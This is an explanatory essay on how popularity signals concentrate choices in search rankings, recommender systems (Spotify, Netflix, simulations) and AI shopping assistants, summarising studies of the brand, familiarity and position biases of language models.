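Differences in taste affect rankings even when everyone sees the same list. Suppose a search page ranks 20 news sites by clicks, three of them left-leaning and 17 right-leaning. Of every 100 readers, 30 always choose a left-leaning site, 30 always choose a right-leaning one, and 40 have no preference. Those who always choose left-leaning sites give each of the three about ten clicks, while those who always choose right-leaning sites give each of the 17 fewer than two. The three left-leaning sites rise to the top, where they also get most of the clicks from readers with no preference.

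Under popularity ranking, a class of items can draw more clicks in total when it has fewer items. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) named this the few-get-richer effect in *The Few-get-richer*. Germano and Sobbrio (2018) had found it in a model of people searching for information, in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*.

In the 2019 model, a reader clicks on an item with probability proportional to

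β^(M − r) × φ

where M is the number of items, r is the item's place in the list and φ is the reader's preference for it. An item gets β times as many clicks as an equally attractive one directly below it. Readers with no preference divide their interest equally between the two classes, so φ is one half divided by the number of items in the class.

Now suppose the smaller class has m items, and one of them stands directly below an item of the larger class. Readers with no preference click on the lower item more often if 1/m is greater than β/(M − m), which is the same as

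m < M/(1 + β)

When this holds, items of the smaller class overtake the others until the whole class is on top. Germano and colleagues proved that if nearly all readers have no preference, a class below this size ends up with more than half of all clicks, and a class with more than βM/(1 + β) items ends up with less than half. With 20 items and β = 1.22, the value they later estimated from an experiment, the two limits are about 9 and 11. Three items at the top would then get 83% of the clicks from readers with no preference, and the 17 below them would get 17%.

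Part of this result comes from an assumption in the model. If position made no difference, readers with no preference would be as likely to choose from the class of three items as from the class of 17. If they instead treated all 20 items alike, only position would affect their clicks. The effect would then depend on whether enough readers sought out the three to lift them up the list.

In simulations, the effect remained when seven times as many readers preferred the larger class as preferred the smaller one. It was stronger when more readers had no preference. In the model, the winning class is predictable but the winning item is not, because items within a class are identical and which one leads is random.

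### Cats and dogs

Germano and colleagues tested the effect with 786 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants first said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then clicked on one of 20 buttons for cat and dog pictures, arranged in a vertical list. Only three or four buttons fitted on the screen at first, and the cat pictures started at the top. The list had 17, 12, 8 or 3 dog pictures. For each number, one group saw the list ordered by clicks so far and another saw it in a fixed order, with about 100 people in each group.

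The table shows the share of clicks that went to dog pictures. The last column comes from simulations of the fitted model, which used the same mix of cat and dog people for every list.

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Ordered by clicks | Fixed order | Ordered by clicks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% | 60% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% | 75% |

When the list was ranked by clicks, three dog pictures drew more clicks in total than 17 did, although the three started in the last places. In the fixed order, the three drew far fewer clicks. The dog pictures' share of clicks was slightly higher with eight of them than with three, probably because the group that saw eight happened to include more dog people (65%, compared with 55% in the group that saw three).

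The researchers ran each list only once, and the clicks in a list influence one another, so a second run could have ended differently. The simulations support the pattern, but the researchers estimated the model's parameters from the same clicks. The proof assumes that few people have a preference, but about 85% of participants had one, so it does not cover this experiment.

If many readers look for websites that spread false news, banning some of them could therefore raise the total traffic of those that remain. By the same reasoning, inserting more items from a minority class for exploration might reduce the clicks that class receives.

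Germano and Sobbrio also asked whether a search engine should personalise its ranking. When everyone wants the answer to the same factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child, one reader's click can help the next reader find a good source. Personalisation limits this help, so in their model a common ranking often does better. They note that a personalised ranking may do better when people's preferences differ, as when they choose where to have dinner. Most choices of music, films and books are closer to the dinner example.

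### How a recommender comes to favour popular items

Many recommenders are collaborative filters, which suggest to each person what people with similar histories have bought or liked. In *The Long Tail* (2006), the journalist Chris Anderson argued that such tools would mainly lead people from hits to niche products. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that they could instead lead people towards hits. A collaborative filter works much like a popularity ranking within a group of similar customers, and it cannot recommend a product that hardly anyone has bought, even to people who would love it.

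Their basic model has two products, white and black. Without a recommendation, each customer chooses white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more in the group, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability r. The next customer therefore buys white with probability p(1 − r) + r when white leads and p(1 − r) when it trails.

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. Without a recommender, white would get 70% of sales every time. With a recommender, it ends up with 85% in about 73% of markets and with 35% in the others. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.30 on average, and the average difference in a product's share between two parallel worlds rises from 0 to about 0.20. If p(1 − r) is greater than one half, white always wins, and by more than without a recommender, so the market becomes more concentrated but stays predictable. For example, with p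 = 0.9 and r = 0.25, white's share grows from 90% to 93%.

A recommender can concentrate the market while introducing each customer to something new. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate this with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B, each user consumes a wider variety of items, but the HHI of the whole market rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

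Fleder and Hosanagar showed in simulations that giving popular items less weight, as some recommenders do, may not be enough to prevent concentration. They added that a recommender can make sales more diverse when it replaces a bestseller list, because the list favours popular products even more.

Recommenders also favour popular items when they are unsure about a person's taste. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a majority and a minority who each like only their own kind of content. The recommender measures each person's taste with some error and shows the content that the person is more likely to like. If the minority is 10% of people and the measurement is perfect, 10% see minority content. If the errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is half the distance between the two groups' tastes, about 6% do.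 If the standard deviation equals the full distance, less than 1% do.

Haupt states this result for any noise that affects the two groups symmetrically, but it does not hold for all such noise. Suppose the minority is 40% of people and the recommender gets only a yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time for both groups. The signal points to the minority for 44% of people, 32% correctly and 12% wrongly. Each of these people is more likely than not to belong to the minority, so the recommender shows minority content to all 44%, which is more than the minority's share. Haupt also proves that if the noise affects the groups differently, the share of minority content can be anything from zero to twice the minority's size.

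Researchers use "popularity bias" to mean at least three things, which *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. The first is how popular the recommended items are. The second is how concentrated recommendations are on a few items, measured by the Gini coefficient or the HHI. The third is how the popularity of a person's recommendations compares with that of the items they chose before. If the songs in someone's history average 1,000 plays and the recommended ones average 1,500, the recommendations are 50% more popular. By this measure, recommending hits to someone who mostly listens to hits involves no bias, although it may still concentrate the market.

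### Early evidence for and against concentration

Popularity information strengthens the leading products when people have similar tastes but can help niche products when tastes differ, according to a 2011 field experiment by Tucker and Zhang cited in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that the same sales figure can be strong for a niche product and weak for one with broad appeal. If 10,000 listeners include 500 folk fans, 400 sales of a folk album suggest that most of the fans liked it, whereas 400 sales of a pop album aimed at everyone are unimpressive.

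A randomised field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) gives some support to Fleder and Hosanagar's prediction. According to Holtz and colleagues, adding a recommender left individual customers' purchases as varied as before or slightly more so, but reduced the variety of sales overall. Aridor and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Calvano and co-authors, in which popularity bias in standard recommendation algorithms concentrated consumption on popular products. Haupt points out that a 2023 simulation by Calvano's group assumed measurement errors twice as large as the differences between consumers. These errors may explain part of the concentration in that simulation, since recommending what most people like is reasonable when the data on individual tastes are so poor.

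Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment at Spotify that compared personalised podcast recommendations with recommendations based on popularity. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries over two weeks in spring 2019, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, Spotify filled the shelf with the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the other, it used a model that took each person's music listening and demographic data and predicted which podcasts they would follow.

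Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%, from a low base of about 0.08 streams, because more people tried a podcast. The researchers estimate that people who would have listened under either version streamed slightly less when the shelf was personalised.

Among people who streamed anything, an individual's listening was 11.5% less varied across podcast categories with the personalised shelf, while differences between listeners grew by 6.0%. Lee and Hosanagar found the reverse, but the two studies measured different things. Holtz and colleagues counted categories such as comedy or true crime, while most earlier work counted individual products. Listening can be spread over more categories and still be concentrated on a few podcasts within each.

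The comparison also differs because Spotify tested its recommender against a popularity list, and Fleder and Hosanagar had already expected a recommender to spread sales more widely than such a list does. Spotify chose both sets of recommendations before the experiment and never updated them, so early listeners could not influence what later ones saw.

### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues studied the effects of improving a recommender. Their experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other used the system that most members had, which Netflix continued to improve. The changes included new ways of training the models, different weights for signals such as viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, and specialised models for parts of the app. None of the changes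 aimed to promote less popular titles.

The researchers divided titles by number of plays into superstars (the top 5%), the long tail (the bottom half) and the middle tail (everything in between). In the group with the improved system, both recommendations and plays shifted from superstars to the middle tail, with almost no change for the long tail. The table shows the changes relative to the frozen system.

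| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |

The concentration of plays fell much less than that of recommendations, probably because people can search for a hit or continue a series whatever the home page suggests. The 1.2% fall is small, as it would lower an HHI of 0.100 only to about 0.099. But it came from two months of routine work on a system that Netflix had been improving for about 20 years. Aridor and colleagues estimate that the gain in viewing days was about 5% of what Netflix would lose by returning to the main type of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

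Plays per visit, the closest of these measures to efficiency, rose. Users also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but the share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes and the share that earned a thumbs-up both fell slightly. People generally like the later titles they try less than the first ones, so the extra plays could explain these drops. After allowing for this, the researchers could not tell whether the titles people switched to suited them better or worse.

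### Why moderately popular titles gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. A viewer's enjoyment of a title is the title's average appeal plus a personal deviation from that average. The recommender suggests one title, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. If it identifies the viewer's favourite, it suggests that title. Otherwise it suggests the superstar.

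For example, suppose 50% of viewers prefer the superstar, 35% the middle title and 15% the niche title. If the recommender identifies 60% of those who prefer the middle title and 10% of those who prefer the niche title, and suggests the superstar to everyone else, the superstar gets 77.5% of recommendations, the middle title 21% and the niche title 1.5%. If an improvement raises the two identification rates to 70% and 12%, the superstar's share falls to 73.7%, while the middle title's rises to 24.5% and the niche title's rises to only 1.8%. Total viewing also rises, because some viewers who would have ignored the superstar now see something they want.

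The model assumes that the middle title gains most from improvements. To justify this, Aridor and colleagues describe a recommender that combines a title's average appeal with uncertain evidence about the viewer. Its score for a title is

μ + wη, with w = ασ²/(1 + ασ²)

Here μ is the average appeal, η is the viewer's measured liking for the title relative to that average, σ² is the variance of tastes, and α is the precision of the evidence. Precision grows with the quality of the technology and the amount of data about the title, so popular titles start with an advantage.

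Suppose σ² is 1 and the average appeals are 1 for the superstar, 0 for the middle title and −1 for the niche title. Relative to these averages, a viewer's measured liking is 0 for the superstar, 1.5 for the middle title and 3 for the niche title. If α is 1 for the middle title, its weight w is 0.5 and it scores 0.75, so the superstar wins with a score of 1. If better technology makes the evidence four times as precise, w rises to 0.8 and the middle title wins with 1.2. The niche title has a tenth as much data as the middle title. Its weight rises from 0.09 to 0.29 and its score from −0.73 to −0.14, so the recommender still passes it over, although it is the viewer's favourite according to the measurements.

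In this version of the model, which titles gain from a better recommender depends on how good it already is. Improving a poor recommender mainly helps it find the people who want the superstar. Middle titles gain most when the recommender is of intermediate quality, and niche titles only when it is extremely good. A smaller or newer platform might therefore see a different pattern from Netflix.

### What an experiment inside one market can miss

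All of the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, so the company was evaluating its own product. The experiment tested a newer recommender against an older one. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so it did not compare popularity ranking with quality ranking.

The experiment is also limited because both groups shared one market. They chose from the same catalogue at the same time, with the same hits in the news. If the improved system made a series popular, people in the frozen group could hear about it from friends. What viewers watch also becomes data for later versions of the recommender, so a small shift in viewing could grow or fade over several rounds. An experiment that randomises people within one market cannot show how this loop would develop if everyone used one system or the other. It also cannot measure unpredictability, which requires comparing outcomes across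 several markets. To study both, a platform would need parallel worlds, each with a recommender trained only on its own users' data.

Researchers have so far relied on simulations for this. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested eight recommendation algorithms by simulating two years of choices based on real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user had a fixed probability of picking from a personal list of 20 recommendations and otherwise chose for themselves. At the end of each simulated month, the researchers retrained the algorithm on the choices it had influenced.

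On the Amazon data, sales generally became more concentrated the more people relied on recommendations. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient after two years was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. Coffee, the best-selling item in one example, sold 36% more when users took 80% of their choices from recommendations than when they took 20%, while some other items lost most of their sales. On the Last.fm data, the changes were much smaller. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person already uses, left listening less concentrated than the other algorithms did.

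At a given level of reliance, concentration also grew over time, but more and more slowly, so it seemed to be levelling off rather than heading for a monopoly. Individual users' choices also became less varied over time at every level of reliance. The recommender is probably not the only cause. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, and another 40% are bestsellers, so habit and popularity would narrow their choices even without it.

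These results do not contradict the Netflix experiment, because a recommender can concentrate sales compared with having none, even though a better recommender concentrates them less than a worse one. The simulation gives little evidence about predictability or efficiency, because it reports averages over five runs without showing how much the winning items differed between runs, and it does not measure how well an item suits the person who chooses it.

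On the Amazon data, the share of the catalogue that an algorithm recommended in an initial test was a good indication of how much it would concentrate sales in the simulation. The three algorithms that concentrated sales most steeply had recommended only 2% to 7% of the catalogue in that test, while the other five had recommended between 39% and 71%. Those three were not consistently more accurate than the others. SGL, the most accurate of the eight in the initial test, also recommended the largest share of the catalogue.

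## AI assistants that recommend and buy products

Many people now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT what to buy, and some assistants can also place the order. The assistant names a few products instead of giving shoppers a long list to scroll through. In the trial-offer model, a product missing from that short list has almost no chance of being tried, however good it is.

Popularity can affect an AI assistant's recommendations at several stages. Well-known products appear more often in the model's training text, and probably also in the web pages it finds when it searches. On a shopping site, the model gets the same ratings, review counts and bestseller labels as a human visitor. Because one model serves many buyers, its tendencies can shift a whole market. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that demand from AI agents may be more uniform than human demand, because models tend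 to reproduce average patterns and the leading ones are trained on largely overlapping text.

### Which brands get into the answer

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured how often assistants mention brands of different popularity. They measured popularity by how often people in Italy searched for a brand's name on Google. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 Italian shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. They asked each question ten times under each condition, with web search on and off, and with and without a short description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers.

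Among the 1,176 brands that came up often enough to analyse, the least popular fifth appeared in fewer than 1% of the assistants' answers, while the most popular fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the assistant. Monaco and colleagues call this popularity bias.

Web search did not reduce the bias toward popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. However, Gemini searched the web for only 44% of its answers with search on, so its two conditions were more alike than they sound. GPT often included popular brands in its first search query, before it had read any web page. In travel, 45% of its mentions of the most popular brands were of names already in that query, compared with 7% for the least popular. The pages it found probably mattered too, since answers that came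 from similar searches tended to mention similar brands.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found much less sign of popularity bias. With search off, they asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None recommended L.L.Bean jackets, Black+Decker drills or Philips coffee makers. A brand's salience, as measured by the market-research company Kantar, had little to do with how prominently the models listed it, except to some extent for cruises.

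The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Of the five other measures of visibility that Malthouse and colleagues tried, including advertising and press coverage, Google search interest best predicted a model's recommendations. Monaco and colleagues defined popularity by Google searches. Neither study measured quality in these open questions, so the results cannot show whether buyers lose anything when assistants favour the brands that people search for.

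Buyers can change the list by describing what they need. When Malthouse and colleagues named only the product category, Craftsman drills appeared in none of the lists. When they gave 20 detailed descriptions of a customer and their plans, the drills appeared in 35% of the lists, while L.L.Bean jackets rose only from 0% to 5%. Using phrases from the brands' own marketing raised the figures to 81% for Craftsman and 89% for L.L.Bean. The models evidently had information about both brands but seldom listed them otherwise. Monaco and colleagues also found that describing a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible slightly weakened popularity bias.

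### A known name against a better product

Monaco and colleagues ran a second study to separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its product. They gave four models (the earlier three, with search off, and DeepSeek-V3.2) a question and five product pages to rank, and changed only the names on one page. That page's average rank was 3.21 under the real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a loss of 0.44 places.

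They call this familiarity bias, meaning that a brand familiar to the model ranks above an unfamiliar one when the content is equal. When the researchers put other real brands on the page, a better-known one ranked only 0.05 places above a less-known one, a difference that could easily be chance. Both kinds of real brand ranked above the invented one. Popularity therefore seems to matter mainly for whether a brand gets into the answer, much as appeal does in the trial-offer model. The model is unlikely to recall a new company and may rank it lower even after reading its page.

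Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a far stronger effect when the products differed only in name. They showed GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

That advantage largely disappeared once the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better figures than the real one, the models chose the real one in only 2% to 5% of trials. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would be chosen half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher, its price 7.3% lower or its reviews 1.6 times as numerous. Claude switched to the invented brand less readily than the other models. At the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude chose the invented brand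 22% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini and 92% for GPT. Results were similar for USB cables and batteries.

Across all trials, price, rating and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in how the models ranked products, while list position explained 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. In a shop where the leading products have almost the same price and rating, brand would explain much more.

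A clearly better newcomer can therefore beat a famous brand if the model is shown both products. When products were nearly tied in MusicLab, chance helped to decide which one won. But if everyone bought skincare through an assistant that behaved as in Chu and Hou's first test, the known brand would win every time among such products. The market would have an unpredictability of 0 and an HHI of 1, even though nine equally good products were available.

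Review count, one of the product attributes in these experiments, is itself a measure of popularity. A brand with 1.6 times as many reviews has probably sold more, so choosing it over a famous brand means favoring one kind of popularity over another. Star ratings are closer to quality, but they differ from the conversion rate that the trial-offer model uses.

### What sellers and shops can change

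Many shops also display claims about sales. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, estimated how much such claims are worth when an AI chooses the product. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

For GPT-4o, a product's claim to be the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A claim to be number one with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%, but one that mentioned only 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%. The 10,000-customer and 100,000-customer claims were worth 1.8% and 8.0% to Claude Sonnet, and 13.4% and 15.1% to Llama-3.3-70B. MusicLab's counts recorded real downloads, but a seller can simply write such a claim, which costs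 even less than placing fake orders.

Sellers can also imitate evidence of quality. Chu and Hou added expert claims, including made-up clinical trials, to an unknown brand's description and changed nothing else. The unknown brand then won 73% of the time. In a set of ten products, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one rival used such claims, but was 94% when all nine did. The claims no longer distinguished the rivals from one another, and the models favored the known brand again.

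In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built an artificial shop to study AI agents that make purchases themselves. In 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw eight products in two rows and bought one. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels to isolate the effect of each. The table shows how often, after each change, an agent would buy a product it would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The row for reviews is calculated from their fitted equation.

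| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The shop's own endorsement affected Claude's and Gemini's choices far more than a slightly better rating did. A shop that endorses its bestsellers could therefore recreate a popularity ranking for AI buyers, whatever order it lists the products in.

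A product's position on the page also affected what the agents bought. If a product moved from the second row to the first, its seller could roughly double the price and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still buy it as often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect, nor did replacing the web page with a plain text list. People also favour the top of a list, but the best place on the page differed between these models, so a site that ranks by quality might need to order products differently for each one.

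Besbes and colleagues have since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that the effect of a product's position still differs between models, and that the agents still favour cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products, avoid sponsored ones and respond strongly to the shop's endorsement.

### One model's habits, many buyers

When a company replaces a model, the purchases of everyone who relies on it may change at once. During Besbes and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The products were the same, but the Fitbit Versa's share of purchases fell by about 25 percentage points, and the most-bought office lamp and toilet paper changed. Comparing parallel worlds that all used the same model would miss this kind of unpredictability, because the worlds would agree with one another both before and after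 the update, even though the most-bought products had changed.

Recommendations can be very stable while the model stays the same. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro 250 questions about five industries in February 2026 and again in September. He counted how often each of ten selected brands per industry appeared in the answers. The brands' average rates of appearance in the two months had a rank correlation of 0.994.

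The three systems also had the same most-mentioned brand for 57.2% of the questions in February and 60.8% in September. That share would have been about 6% if each system had named its usual brands regardless of the question. GPT and Gemini, which answered without searching the web, matched each other more often (74% in February) than either matched Perplexity (64%), which searches it. Żatuchin counted only the ten selected brands, so these figures may overstate agreement, because the brands each system mentioned most could be outside that list. The systems may also have agreed because the brand they named was the most suitable one, so agreement does not prove bias.

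Such agreement could concentrate sales. In February, all three systems had the same top brand for 57% of questions, and exactly two did for another 30%. As a rough calculation, suppose that each system had a third of the buyers, who all bought its top brand. The HHI for a question would be 1 if all three systems agreed, 0.56 if two did and 0.33 if none did, or about 0.78 on average. Using several assistants would therefore do little to spread sales. Real sales would be less concentrated, because most answers mention several brands and buyers don't always take the first.

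Over a whole industry, recommendations were much less concentrated. The Gini coefficient of the ten brands' mention rates averaged 0.30 in both months. In every industry it was below the Gini coefficient of the brands' sizes, which Żatuchin measured mainly by revenue. Among business-software companies it was 0.19, against 0.81 for size, and HubSpot appeared more often than Salesforce, which has more than ten times its revenue. These figures are for mentions, not sales. An assistant that recommends different brands for different needs can still send nearly everyone with the same need to the same brand.

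### The loop that nobody has measured

All these tests record which products models choose, either from a given set or from what they already know, but not what happens afterwards. If assistants recommend a brand, it may sell more, and then collect more reviews, articles and web searches. Later models may learn from those reviews and articles or find them online, and recommend the brand even more. Monaco and colleagues suggest that such a loop could exist, but their data do not follow brands over time.

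The closest experiment so far is a simulation of freight transport. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, had 50 customers use language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose among 20 carriers every day for a month. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier. Demand then spread to other carriers because the most popular one ran out of capacity and raised its price. Carriers without ratings got some of the work, and their ratings came to reflect their true reliability.

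Final concentration varied widely between simulated markets, mostly because each market had a different set of carriers. This variation is therefore not the unpredictability that parallel worlds measure. Telling the models how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third, while mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect. Songs, films and apps never run out, and their prices need not rise with demand, so buyers in those markets would have much less reason to move away from the favourite.

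Another simulation, a replica of MusicLab with language models as listeners, did let earlier choices influence later ones, but only through displayed counts and rankings. The models did not learn from the sales.

The 2025 shopping data allow a guess about part of the loop. In Besbes and colleagues' fitted equation, a product's appeal to an agent rises with a power of its review count. The exponent corresponds to r in the earlier model of popularity signals, with reviews in place of sales. The estimates are 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Since all three are below 1, no product would disappear and the effect of early luck would fade, provided that the shop did not also rank by sales.

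The loop would still magnify differences between products. Suppose that agents made all the purchases and that reviews grew in proportion to sales. A product that would sell 1.5 times as much as a rival with the same number of reviews, because of its price and rating for example, would end up selling 2.0 times as much under Claude Sonnet 4, 2.3 times under Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.7 times under GPT-4.1. These figures extrapolate beyond the data, because the researchers mostly varied review counts within a factor of about three, while those of real products can differ by a factor of thousands.

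As with conventional recommenders, measuring the whole loop directly would require parallel worlds, and training a separate language model for each would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to study model updates, which can change the brands an assistant recommends while the products stay the same. Researchers could check whether the brands that gained recommendations went on to gain sales and web coverage, and whether the next model recommended them even more often.
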